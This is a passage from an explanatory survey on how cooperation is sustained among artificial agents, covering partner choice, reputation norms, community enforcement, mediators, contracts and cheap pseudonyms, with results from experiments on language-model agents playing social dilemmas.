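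The same thing can happen when agents leave instead of starting again. Suppose some agents in the running example wait one round before cooperating and others wait two. When the two types meet, the two-round agent exploits the one-round agent, because it is still defecting when its partner begins to help. One-round agents average 1.8 per round with each other, while two-round agents average 1.62. But in a mixed population, one-round agents earn more than two-round agents only if they make up more than about 63 percent of the agents looking for partners. If there are equal numbers of each, two-round agents spread and everyone ends up earning less.

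A mixture of cautious and trusting agents can also be stable, and can do better than uniform caution. In one example from Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, each agent gets 55 from mutual cooperation, and an agent that cheats a cooperator gets 60. About 88 percent of the agents looking for partners cooperate at once, and the rest wait one round. The cautious agents exploit the trusting ones, but they also make switching partners risky, so trusting agents have a reason to keep the partners they have. The mixture is stable only if cheating adds little to the payoff from cooperation. In the running example, where cheating raises the payoff from 2 to 3, cautious agents do better whatever the mixture, and trusting ones disappear.

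Some information about a new partner's past would shorten the initial trust-building period. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, a player can give its partner a letter once the two have begun to cooperate. Nobody can verify the letter's contents, but its existence alone reduces the number of trust-building rounds. A hospital's agent with such a letter could start exchanging supplier reports sooner, as long as agents that had never cooperated with anyone couldn't write their own.

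### How leaving sorts partners

Agents that leave defectors also change who meets whom. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014), in *Leave and let leave*, isolate this effect with agents that always cooperate or always defect, and can respond to a partner's move only by staying or leaving. The most important strategy always cooperates and leaves only partners that defect.

Suppose the running example includes these cooperators and defectors that leave after every round. Two cooperators stay together for ten rounds on average, and every other pair splits up after one. Agents without a partner enter a common pool, where they are paired at random. Most cooperators are in lasting pairs at any time, so few of them are in the pool, while the defectors return to it every round. If cooperators make up half of the pool, they make up 85 percent of the population.

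Cooperators and defectors earn the same when cooperators make up 61 percent of the pool and 91 percent of the population. At that point, a defector meets a cooperator 61 percent of the time, a cooperator meets another cooperator 94 percent of the time, and both average 1.82 per round. The difference between those two percentages is the assortment r, which is one third and equals c/b. This assortment arose without anyone matching the agents by type or giving them a tag to look for.

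This mixture is stable. Defectors find more victims in the pool and increase when they are below 9 percent of the population, but mostly meet each other and decline when they are above it. Leaving therefore limits defectors to a level at which 85 percent of pairs still cooperate, though it doesn't eliminate them and hardly protects cooperators from the first few. Cooperators need to make up about 9 percent of the population to get started, because below that they rarely find each other.

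Relationships have to last longer for this to work than for the other two arrangements. The table gives the requirements at b = 3 and c = 1, and the turnover that each arrangement can withstand if δ is otherwise 0.9:

| Arrangement | Shortest average relationship | Highest turnover per round | Average payoff per round without turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat in fixed pairs | 1.5 rounds | 39% | 2 |
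| One opening round, then cooperation, with free leaving | 2 rounds | 25% | 1.80 |
| Immediate cooperation, leaving only defectors | 4 rounds | 9% | 1.82 |

### What newcomers do to the pool

In a population of 1,000 agents at the stable mixture, about 233 look for a partner in each round, 141 cooperators and 92 defectors. Suppose a developer launches 100 new agents. If they all cooperate at first, the pool of agents looking for partners becomes 72 percent cooperative, and a defector's expected payoff in that round rises from 1.82 to 2.17, which makes it a good time to cheat a partner and leave. If all 100 are defectors, the pool falls to 42 percent cooperative, and anyone who leaves a partner will probably meet a defector next. That discourages cheating, but it also makes it harder for a cooperator to replace a bad partner.

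Steady turnover has a similar effect even if newcomers are no different from everyone else, because it keeps breaking up cooperative pairs and sending the remaining partners back to the pool. In a population with 10 percent defectors and no turnover, cooperators average 1.80 per round and defectors 1.77. With 5 percent turnover and newcomers of the same mixture, cooperators average 1.77 and defectors 2.08. Defectors now do better because the cooperative share of the pool has risen from 59 to 69 percent.

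Izquierdo and colleagues simulated 400 agents, adding 1 to each of the running example's payoffs. An agent's successor usually copied a strategy with probability proportional to that strategy's earnings, but 5 percent of newcomers received a strategy at random. When agents lived for fewer than about 9 rounds on average, cooperation almost vanished. When they lived for more than about 38 rounds, the population became cooperative from any starting point. In between, either outcome was possible. If relationships end only when an agent is replaced, the running example's δ = 0.9 corresponds to a lifetime of about 20 rounds, which falls in this middle range.

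At a lifetime of 20 rounds, both partners cooperated in 68 percent of pairs during cooperative periods, compared with a predicted 86 percent for a population without random newcomers. But the random newcomers also helped the population escape from defection. When only 1 percent of newcomers were random, cooperation was assured only at lifetimes above 182 rounds, and when 0.1 percent were random, the lifetime had to exceed 1,000 rounds. Agents in an open market could therefore cooperate less during cooperative periods than those in a closed one, but return to cooperation sooner after it collapses.

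### Leaving compared with retaliating

An agent that meets a defector can either leave or stay and stop cooperating. *Repeated games with partner choice* compares two strategies that both begin with one round of defection and then cooperate. They differ in the response if the partner defects after that: one is to leave, and the other is to stay and defect in every later round.

Staying and retaliating contains a lone defector better than leaving does. In the running example, an agent that always defects but never leaves averages only 0.27 per round among retaliators, because it gains once and then remains in a relationship where both sides defect. Among agents that leave, it averages 1.42, because each departure lets it exploit a new partner. The residents earn 1.8 in both cases, so the defector always earns less than they do, but by a much smaller margin when they leave.

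As defectors become more common, leaving does better. Defectors that cooperators have left fill the pool and mostly meet each other, while an agent that leaves still has some chance of finding a cooperative partner. In the running example, retaliators outearn leavers only when defectors make up more than 95 percent of the pool, and by then both earn less than the defectors. The same pattern holds generally in the model, so whenever reciprocators are outcompeting defectors, leavers spread faster than retaliators.

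The same study simulated 100 agents that could use strategies of any complexity, both with and without the option to leave. Averaged over a wide range of b/c and δ values, cooperation was 42 percent higher when agents could leave. That figure depends on the upper limit chosen for b/c, which was 6, but cooperation was at least as high with the option to leave at every combination tested. This is good evidence that partner choice supports cooperation in an open population, because the agents knew nothing about new partners and no fixed structure kept similar agents together.

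Part of the improvement comes from a new way out of universal defection. Among defectors, an agent that defects and then leaves earns the same as everyone else, so it can spread by drift. Once such agents are common, a newcomer can use staying as a signal. It defects once, stays, and cooperates if its partner has stayed too. It loses nothing against agents that leave, and it gains whenever it meets its own kind. This route works at any δ, whereas the one through suspicious tit-for-tat requires long relationships.

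Leaving doesn't stop indirect invasion. Agents that no longer leave can spread by drift, as unconditional cooperators do among tit-for-tat agents, and defectors can then exploit them. *Repeated games with partner choice* proves that no single-strategy equilibrium is safe from this kind of invasion. But the assortment that leaving creates slows it down. If defectors arrive while some agents still leave, they harm the stayers more, and selection removes some of the stayers before they can take over.

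### Choosiness and the supply of partners

Partners vary in how much they cooperate, so an agent has to decide how much is enough for it to stay. McNamara and colleagues (2008) modeled how choosiness and cooperation evolve together, giving each individual a level of generosity and a minimum it would accept from a partner. As *Repeated games with partner choice* notes, individuals in this kind of model can punish a stingy partner only by leaving, because they cannot become less generous toward it. Being choosy is worthwhile only if partners differ, because if everyone gave the same amount, an agent that left would do no better with a new partner.

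How choosy an agent should be also depends on who else is available. The biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein argued in 1994 that animals choose partners in "biological markets", where supply and demand determine how partner choice affects cooperation. Suppose the hotel's purchasing agent answers only half of the hospital's reports with one of its own. The hospital's agent averages 0.5 per round if it keeps cooperating with this partner. In the running example's stable mixture, it would average 1.82 by leaving to look for a full cooperator. It should stay with the hotel's agent only if cooperators make up less than about 9 percent of the pool.

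A developer might therefore do better to let an agent's standards vary with the market than to fix them in a prompt. An agent with a fixed, high standard would keep searching through a pool of defectors and lose 1 each time it cooperated with one. An agent that accepts anything cooperates unconditionally, whatever its instructions on reciprocity.

### Language models that can leave

Researchers have given language models the option to leave, but they haven't yet isolated its effect. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, ran tournaments of six agents that could end a match after any round. Each agent had too few rounds in total to play every match to its limit, so staying in a bad match used up rounds it could have played in other matches. All six agents ran on the same small open-weight model, and the prompts called the moves "action a" and "action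 b" to avoid suggesting the right answer.

In one condition, each agent played all the others for its own score. In another, two teams of three competed, with matches only between teams. A third combined the two, with matches inside and between teams. The table gives the share of moves that were cooperative, with the share for the first round of each match in brackets:

| Model | Individual play | Team competition | Both |
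|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| Cogito 14B | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

Cooperation was higher in the first round than afterwards in eight of the nine cases, and equal in the ninth. If the agents had discovered a trust-building phase, they would have cooperated little in the first round and more later. Phi4's cooperation often declined as a tournament went on, especially in individual play. Five tournaments per condition are too few to be sure of small differences, but none of these results suggests that agents started cautiously and then settled down with good partners.

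Tonini and Galke mainly asked whether team rivalry and repeated play together raise cooperation more than either does alone. For Qwen3 and Phi4, the combination produced the highest cooperation rates, mostly because teammates cooperated with each other. But the prompts also differed between conditions, telling agents to seek the highest personal score, the highest group score, or both, so the wording may explain part of the difference. Agents could also leave in all three conditions, so the results don't show whether that option raised or lowered cooperation. Repeating the individual tournament with leaving disabled would settle this with little extra work.

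### Language models that meet as strangers

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied forced endings in *SODE*. Five agents played a series of episodes. In each one, every pair met for exactly 10 rounds, and the prompt stated this limit. Between episodes the researchers removed all identities. An agent could see how earlier partners had behaved, but not whether its current partner was one of them, so every relationship began between strangers.

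The researchers then told two of the five agents to be "resilient cooperators", which cooperate by default, retaliate only briefly and don't defect just because the end is near. The other three received no such instruction. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, these three cooperated 9 percentage points more than agents in a group without resilient cooperators. Among ordinary instruction-tuned models, they cooperated 10 points less:

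| Model | Change in the other agents' cooperation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (reasoning) | +12 |
| Olmo-3-7B (reasoning) | +1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | −12 |
| Gemma-3-12B (instruction-tuned) | −9 |

A few cooperative agents can improve or worsen the behaviour of strangers, even when agents can't build lasting relationships. The division between reasoning and instruction-tuned models is tentative because only five small models were tested, and Olmo barely responded. In every model, the resilient cooperators themselves cooperated less in mixed groups than among their own kind, by 4 points for Qwen3 and 24 for Gemma.

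Jung and colleagues also found a reason longer relationships might not make some models more cooperative. In 30-round games against scripted partners, Qwen3 often treated each round as if it were the only one. In one case, it assigned its partner a probability p of cooperating, calculated an expected payoff of 3p for cooperating and 4p + 1 for defecting, and defected. The calculation is correct for a single round, but it leaves out how the partner will respond in the next. An agent that reasons this way will defect at any continuation probability, although selection may still remove it if other agents are more patient.

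Qwen3 cooperated 53 percentage points more with generous partners than with exploitative ones. The gap rose to 80 points when the prompt included a brief reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. Llama cooperated slightly more with exploitative partners than with generous ones, with or without the reminder. An operator could therefore get more reciprocity from a model like Qwen3 by adding a sentence to the prompt, without making relationships longer.

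The agents did use information about strangers when they had it. In single-round games where the researchers showed agents their partner's recent moves and a score based on them, reasoning models cooperated 53 points more with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones. The difference was 37 points for instruction-tuned models, which had hardly distinguished generous partners from exploitative ones in the 30-round games.

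## Reputation among strangers

An agent can retaliate against a partner, or leave it, only after dealing with it. When every encounter is with a stranger, neither response deters defection, because a defector never meets its victims again. Cooperation then depends on how other agents respond to the defection. They usually need a record of what happened, but game theorists have found that cooperation is possible in principle without one.

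### Punishment without records

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can cooperate even if its members know only their own experience. Each agent cooperates until it sees a defection, then permanently defects against everyone. Its later partners do the same, so defection spreads until it reaches the agent that started it.

Suppose 1,000 agents play the running example's game (b = 3, c = 1) with a new random partner in every round, and let δ now be the chance that the whole game continues for another round. After one agent defects, the number of defecting agents roughly doubles each round at first. After ten rounds 64 percent of agents defect, and after twelve nearly all do. At δ = 0.9, the first defector earns about 18.9 in total, compared with 20 if it had kept cooperating, so the threat of spreading defection is barely enough to deter it.

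Defection takes longer to spread back to the first defector in a larger population. The first defector breaks even at about 2,000 agents and comes out ahead among 10,000, earning 22.2. Longer games easily offset this advantage, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the population. At δ = 0.99, a defector among a million agents earns less than 60, while a cooperator earns 200.

Carrying out the threat to defect may not be in an agent's interest, though. As Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16*, an agent that sees the first defection may prefer to keep cooperating, because that slows the spread of defection. Kandori's solution works if an agent loses enough by cooperating with a defector, but in large populations the loss has to be implausibly large.

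*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) adds amnesties instead. In each round, a random number that everyone can see determines whether punishment continues or all agents go back to cooperating. One more defecting agent makes less difference when many others already defect. So if amnesties are just frequent enough that an agent neither gains nor loses by starting the spread of defection, it will be willing to continue the spread once it has started. With 2,000 agents and δ = 0.99, this requires an amnesty about once every eleven rounds.

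Amnesties also limit the damage from mistakes. Under permanent punishment, a single accidental defection eventually ends cooperation for everyone. With amnesties, if each of the 2,000 agents makes a wrong move once in a million rounds, someone errs about every 500 rounds, and the population recovers in eleven rounds on average. But if each agent errs once in a thousand rounds, the population averages two errors per round, and defection starts spreading again as soon as an amnesty ends. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, notes that Ellison's result holds when errors become rare in a population of fixed size, but not when the population grows and the number of errors per round stays the same.

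Agents that always defect do more harm than occasional errors. Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya proved that if each agent has some fixed chance, however small, of being a permanent defector, average payoffs in a large enough anonymous population fall almost to the level of universal defection. This happens no matter how patient the agents are. An ordinary agent can start behaving like a permanent defector and escape punishment, because in a large population nobody can tell whether there are 50 defectors or 51.

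Recognising partners isn't enough to sustain reciprocity if any two agents rarely meet. The information an agent needs to keep track of everybody grows with the population, but each encounter reveals only whether one partner cooperated. Cooperation becomes possible again, under fairly mild conditions, if partners gossip before they play, telling each other what they know about everyone else. Two AI purchasing agents could exchange notes on thousands of others in a second, far more than people could.

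### How punishing a defector can ruin an agent's name

Models of reputation usually pair a donor, which can help or refuse, with a recipient in each encounter. Observers then update the donor's reputation. Under the simplest rule, image scoring, a donor gets a good reputation for helping and a bad one for refusing, whoever the recipient was. Donors help recipients with good reputations and refuse the rest.

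The alternative is standing, a rule that Robert Sugden proposed, under which a donor loses its good name only by refusing a recipient that has one. The two rules lead to very different results once somebody punishes a defector. In this sequence all agents start with a good name, and the defector is an airline's purchasing agent:

| Encounter | Under image scoring | Under standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The airline's agent refuses to help the hotel's | The airline's agent gets a bad name | The airline's agent gets a bad name |
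| 2. The hospital's agent refuses to help the airline's | The hospital's agent gets a bad name | The hospital's agent keeps its good name |
| 3. The hotel's agent meets the hospital's | It refuses, and gets a bad name | It helps, and keeps its good name |
| 4. A school's agent meets the hotel's | It refuses, and gets a bad name | It helps, and keeps its good name |

Under image scoring, one defection left four agents with bad reputations, although only one of them had tried to exploit another. The hospital's agent saved 1 by refusing to help the defector, the airline's agent, but then missed out on help worth 3 from the hotel's agent. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes this as the main objection to image scoring. An agent that looks ahead would protect its own reputation by helping the airline's agent. If every agent does this, they all cooperate unconditionally,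 and defectors prosper. Accidental refusals start the same chain of refusals, and *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites several models in which such errors prevent image scoring from stabilising cooperation.

The problem affects any record that contains only an agent's own moves. In the donation game, a donor saves c by refusing to help, whoever the recipient is. It does better by helping a good recipient only if refusing would reduce its later payoff by more than c, and better by refusing a bad recipient only if the reduction would be less than c. A record that doesn't distinguish between the two refusals leads to the same later loss for both, so it can't give the donor a reason to help good recipients and refuse bad ones. If the loss is exactly c, the donor is indifferent and could do both.

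Adding a little context to the record is enough to fix this. Wolitzky describes such a record for the game in which both agents move at once. An agent stays in good standing as long as each of its past encounters ended with both sides cooperating or both defecting. Agents in good standing cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. An agent can therefore punish a defector without losing its good standing, because the defector is defecting too. A more elaborate version tolerates errors if they are rare and agents stay in the population for a long time.

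People seem to consider context, at least sometimes, when they judge others. In the experiment in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, refusing to help usually lowered a donor's reputation, but refusing a recipient with a bad reputation left it unchanged. In older experiments cited by Tewolde and colleagues, a simple rule based only on the donor's action explained people's behaviour better.

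Context matters less when agents can avoid a partner. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate has no reason to walk away, so observers don't need to judge whether a departure was justified. In the simulations of *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, agents that couldn't choose partners cooperated about 85 percent of the time under standing. With partner choice, they cooperated 96 percent of the time under both standing and image scoring. A marketplace that lets agents decline to deal with each other could therefore rely on a much simpler record.

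Simple records must still work when some agents always defect. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, study agents that see a few of a partner's past actions. A small share of agents committed to fixed behaviour is enough to destabilise earlier schemes of this kind, but they found a combination of strategies that withstands these agents.

### When observers disagree

Standing works only if observers agree about who deserved to be refused. Suppose the hotel's agent knows that the airline's agent is a defector, but the school's agent doesn't. When the hospital's agent refuses to help the airline's agent, the hotel's agent sees a justified punishment, while the school's agent sees a refusal to help an agent in good standing. The school's agent then refuses to help the hospital's agent when they meet, and the hotel's agent thinks badly of the school's agent for it. Because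 the school's agent lacked one piece of information about the airline's agent, the observers now also disagree about the hospital's and school's agents.

Disagreements about reputation weaken even the best rules. The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight social norms, now known as the leading eight, that can maintain cooperation despite errors. But *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* notes that they assumed a central authority that assigns each agent one public reputation. When agents judge for themselves from noisy information, the leading eight become less effective, because each disagreement affects how observers interpret later encounters. Image scoring avoids this by ignoring the recipient's reputation. Observers who use it misjudge punishers, but all observers of an encounter make the same mistake.

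Observers can also disagree because they value cooperation with different groups. *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (Schnell and Muthukrishna, 2024) models agents that can each pay into a fund for their local group, a fund for the whole population, or neither. Members of each local group then use reputation to decide whether to help each other. If an entire local group can switch at once, local cooperation displaces global cooperation unless the global fund creates more value than all the local funds together would. With five groups and a local contribution worth 2, a global contribution would have to be worth more than 10.

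The same could happen if each developer ran its own ratings. An agent might keep an excellent rating on its developer's platform by helping the other agents there, while refusing to help any from outside. Outsiders could learn little from that rating about how the agent would treat them.

### How language models judge others

Agents built on language models may have to interpret records themselves, so the norms these models apply matter. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) measured the norms of 21 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. Each model read 43,200 short descriptions of a donor helping or refusing to help a recipient. Each description included the model's supposed earlier opinion of the recipient, and the model had to say whether the donor was good or bad.

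Almost all the models agreed about good recipients, judging that helping them is good and refusing them is bad. They disagreed about bad recipients. Pires and colleagues compared their answers with four standard norms, and then modelled how much a population would cooperate if everyone used the same norm and shared one public reputation for each member:

| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Modelled cooperation |
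|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

The evolutionary model had 100 agents. Each could help everyone, help no one, or help only those with a good reputation, and agents tended to copy others that were more successful. Helping created five times as much value as the helper gave up, compared with three times in the running example. Actions and judgements each went wrong 1 percent of the time.

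Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, so a population that relied on them would cooperate in roughly half to three quarters of encounters. Newer and larger versions within a family tended to be closer to simple standing, which makes better use of context. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, the most effective norm in the table. GPT-4o treated bad recipients much as simple standing does, but it sometimes approved of donors that refused good ones, which was enough to keep cooperation low.

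The ranking changed when each agent formed its own opinions and didn't share them. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm fell to almost zero. A stern judge that misjudges a recipient also misjudges the donor, whether the donor helped or refused. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was close to image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation but held up much better without a public record. Which model makes the best judge therefore depends on whether the market has a central record.

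The judgements also varied with details that should be irrelevant. Nearly all the models judged donors somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background suggested by the donor's name, though the situation affected their judgements more than either. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the most consistent models, while Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B were very sensitive to names and phrasing.

Prompts could shift the norms. When told that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all four of the models shown moved towards image scoring. This helps when opinions are private, but with a public record it would reduce cooperation among agents that had been using simple standing.

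Pires and colleagues modelled people who all adopt the judgements of one language model. Cooperation would be harder in a market with many developers, because their agents would apply different norms to the same events. An observer that uses image scoring and one that uses stern judging disagree about every donor that deals with a bad recipient. The study leaves mixtures of models to future work, so nobody knows how much cooperation they would support. Updates could also cause disagreements, since two models from the same developer, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had very different norms. The models in the study are now old, and these differences between versions are a good reason to repeat the measurements on current ones.

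### Testing reputation against other mechanisms

In CoopEval, the study that found language models defecting in one-round dilemmas, Tewolde and colleagues also tested four ways of making cooperation worthwhile. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff.
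- **Public goods game:** three players decide whether to contribute to a fund, which grows by half and is split equally.
- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If they match, both receive that number. Otherwise both receive the lower one, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Each player gains by going just below the other, which drives both down to 2.

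The first mechanism was repetition with the same partners. The second was reputation, where partners changed at random every round and each agent saw what its new partner had done in the last three. One version of reputation showed only those encounters, and the other also showed the histories of the agents the partner had met. The third and fourth mechanisms, mediation and contracts, need no history. Scores run from 0 for universal defection to 1 for universal cooperation:

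| Mechanism | Average score with all six models equally common | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own encounters | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, with wider histories | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller reputation system can all support full cooperation among rational players. For the mechanisms that depend on future rounds, the game must be likely enough to continue. The simpler reputation system can also support full cooperation, under a weaker definition of equilibrium. The gaps between the scores therefore reflect how the models played, not limits on what the mechanisms could achieve.

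Reputation's scores also varied widely between games, which the average doesn't show. On the same scale, the simpler version scored 0.67 in the trust game, 0.41 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.17 in the public goods game and 0.04 in the traveller's dilemma. In the last two, every model except the two Gemini models defected between 50 and 100 percent of the time in the first round, before anyone had a record, so bad reputations were common from the start.

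### Why more history did not help

The models don't seem to have used wider histories to tell a justified punishment from an attempt to exploit someone, which is how those histories should have helped. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history at all. A separate model that analysed their written reasoning found no appeals to reciprocity under reputation, but 58 percent of decisions mentioned uncertainty about the other players.

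Tewolde and colleagues suggest that language models may not handle long histories well. In the prisoner's dilemma, both reputation systems did better when agents saw two rounds of history than when they saw three or four. The evidence that wider histories do harm is weaker, because almost two thirds of the gap between the two reputation scores comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers tried five combinations of history length and continuation probability, and wider histories gave a higher average in two of them. They ran each combination of models only three times, so small differences mean little.

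A summary of a partner's past behavior might work better than a log. Jung and colleagues gave their agents a score alongside the partner's recent moves, and the agents cooperated far more with high-scoring partners. CoopEval's agents had to work out for themselves what the log meant. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and games.

Coarse records can have an advantage even when agents understand the details perfectly. Wolitzky describes a model by Bhaskar and Thomas in which lenders see a borrower's last T loans. A lender has no reason to refuse a borrower whose only default is about to drop off the record, so the punishment lasts only T − 1 periods. Lenders can anticipate this too, which shortens the punishment again, and so on until there is none left. If lenders see only whether the borrower defaulted at some point in the last T periods, they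 can't single out the borrowers whose defaults are about to expire, and lending becomes possible again.

### How mediators and contracts work

A mediator is a third party that will make an agent's move for it, according to a plan that everybody can read in advance. Suppose the hospital's and the hotel's purchasing agents can both use a mediator with the following plan. If both agents delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that one. The payoffs in the running example are:

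| Payoff to the hospital's agent | Hotel's agent delegates | Hotel's agent cooperates by itself | Hotel's agent defects by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperate by itself | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Defect by itself | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Whatever the other agent does, delegating to the mediator is at least as good as any other choice, and it is better when the other agent also delegates. Two agents can therefore cooperate in a single encounter without knowing anything about each other, as long as both trust the mediator to follow its plan.

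A contract changes the payoffs. The two agents might agree that anyone who defects pays the other agent 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, while cooperating with a cooperator still earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 1 after the payment, and defecting earns 0 because the two payments cancel. Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does, and any payment above c has the same effect. But somebody has to enforce the payment, and the defector's operator must still be there to make it.

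In CoopEval, the agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one and voted for every proposal it approved of. A winning contract took effect only if every player accepted it. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 percent of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did, as did 94 percent in the public goods game. A group often needed only one well-designed proposal.

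Mediation scored lower than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified an action as best in every case but still chose at random, to remain unpredictable.

Contracts can also leave an agent worse off. They move money between players, so one agent can gain at another's expense and earn more than it would if everyone cooperated. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. These averages varied widely between runs, but an operator would still want to limit what its agent can sign.

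Neither delegation nor contracts guarantee cooperation. An agent gains nothing by delegating or accepting a contract if no other agent does, so universal defection remains an equilibrium.

### What selection among six models can show

The rise from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition is some of the best evidence that competition can strengthen reciprocity. Tewolde and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics and found the largest effect in games where the models had cooperated least, such as the public goods game, where the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.99. Models that often defected, such as GPT-4o, earned less because their partners defected in return, and their share of the population shrank. Without any mechanism, the same process had favoured defectors, so the outcome depended on the rules of the game as well as selection.

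But the population was closed, so no developer could update one of the six models or release a seventh to exploit the survivors. Agents in a repeated game also knew they were facing the same partners, and none could escape a bad record by starting again under a new name.

These restrictions matter most once almost everyone cooperates, because that is when an indirect invasion can begin. Such an invasion needs both chance and new arrivals. Replicator dynamics leave out both, so the simulation couldn't show one.

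Tewolde and colleagues did not apply selection to agents that had to rely on reputation, so their result does not show how selection acts among strangers. They calculated the effects of selection from the payoffs of each combination of models, but under reputation an agent's payoff depends on a series of changing partners.

A new entrant would have less room to exploit the mediator in the example above, because it can't earn more than 0 from an agent that delegates unless it delegates too.

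## Cheap identities and discarded records

A bad record hurts an agent only while the agent keeps the name attached to it. If new names are easy to get, operators can whitewash by returning under a new name after each offence. This defeats direct reciprocity, because the victim no longer recognises the cheat, and indirect reciprocity, because nobody else does either. Communities can respond by making new names harder to get or by treating newcomers badly, but both responses also harm honest newcomers.

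### Whitewashers against tit-for-tat

*The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) studies a whitewasher, an agent that always defects and takes a new identity after every interaction. In the running example (b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9), a whitewasher earns 3 in every round from tit-for-tat agents, or 30 in total, the same as a defector that changes partners every round. Tit-for-tat agents earn 20 from each other, and a defector that keeps both its name and its partner earns only 3.

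Being wary of strangers doesn't solve the problem. If tit-for-tat agents cooperate with a stranger only with probability p, the whitewasher averages pb per round and the residents average p(b − c), so the whitewasher does better unless p is zero. Rare tit-for-tat agents can spread among whitewashers only if more than c/b of their dealings, one third here, are with each other. Unconditional cooperators face the same threshold, because being able to retaliate doesn't help an agent that can't recognise who cheated it.

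An identity cost can restore the balance. Let T be the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, w the continuation probability (δ in the running example) and C the cost of an identity. A whitewasher pays C in every round and earns (T − C)/(1 − w) in total. A tit-for-tat agent pays it once and earns R/(1 − w) − C. The whitewasher does worse if

C > (T − R)/w.

In the donation game, T − R equals c, so tit-for-tat earns more than whitewashing when a new name costs more than c/δ, or about 1.11. An agent that cheats saves c now but must buy a new name if there is another round. At a price of C = 1.2, whitewashers earn 18 and tit-for-tat agents earn 18.8.

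A whitewasher can't avoid this by changing its name less often. After cheating, it can pay C to collect b as a stranger again, or keep its name and get nothing, so it renames itself every round if C is below b and never if C is above b. If a relationship is long enough to deter ordinary defectors, δ exceeds c/b. This puts c/δ below b, so the identity cost never needs to be higher than the benefit of a single act of help.

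### Helping strangers less than known partners

Feldman and Chuang also model indirect reciprocity under image scoring, which gives a donor a bad score for any refusal. Discriminators know another discriminator's score with probability q. They help a recipient whose score they know only if it is good, and they help strangers, whose scores they don't know, with probability p. Whitewashers never help anyone and are always strangers.

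Discriminators can survive only if p is below one half, because half of all agents start with a good score. A known agent initially gets help half the time, so a record is an advantage only if strangers get help less often. Discriminators can survive at higher values of p if everyone starts with a good score, but whitewashers always win if everyone starts with a bad one.

Keeping p below one half doesn't guarantee survival. In the running example, if discriminators know each other's scores nine times in ten and make up nearly the whole population, p must be below about 0.27. At δ = 0.99, it must be below 0.11. Longer games favour whitewashers because refusing a stranger sets off the same chain of bad scores as punishing a defector. Eventually only a share p of discriminators have good scores, so a known agent gets help no more often than a stranger.

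Once the whitewashers are gone, discriminators average ½p(b − c) per round, which is p times the payoff from full cooperation. A population that helps strangers 27 percent of the time therefore gets 27 percent of the possible gain. Much of the lost gain is due to image scoring, which lowers agents' scores for refusing strangers. A rule that excused these refusals would stop bad scores from spreading, but honest strangers would still go without help.

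### Making newcomers pay dues

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) gives agents much better records and reaches a more favourable result. Everyone can see the full history of every identifier, but anyone can take a new one for free. In each period, agents meet random partners and play a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, so each agent gets 1 per period under full cooperation. Newcomers then replace a share α of the agents (the turnover).

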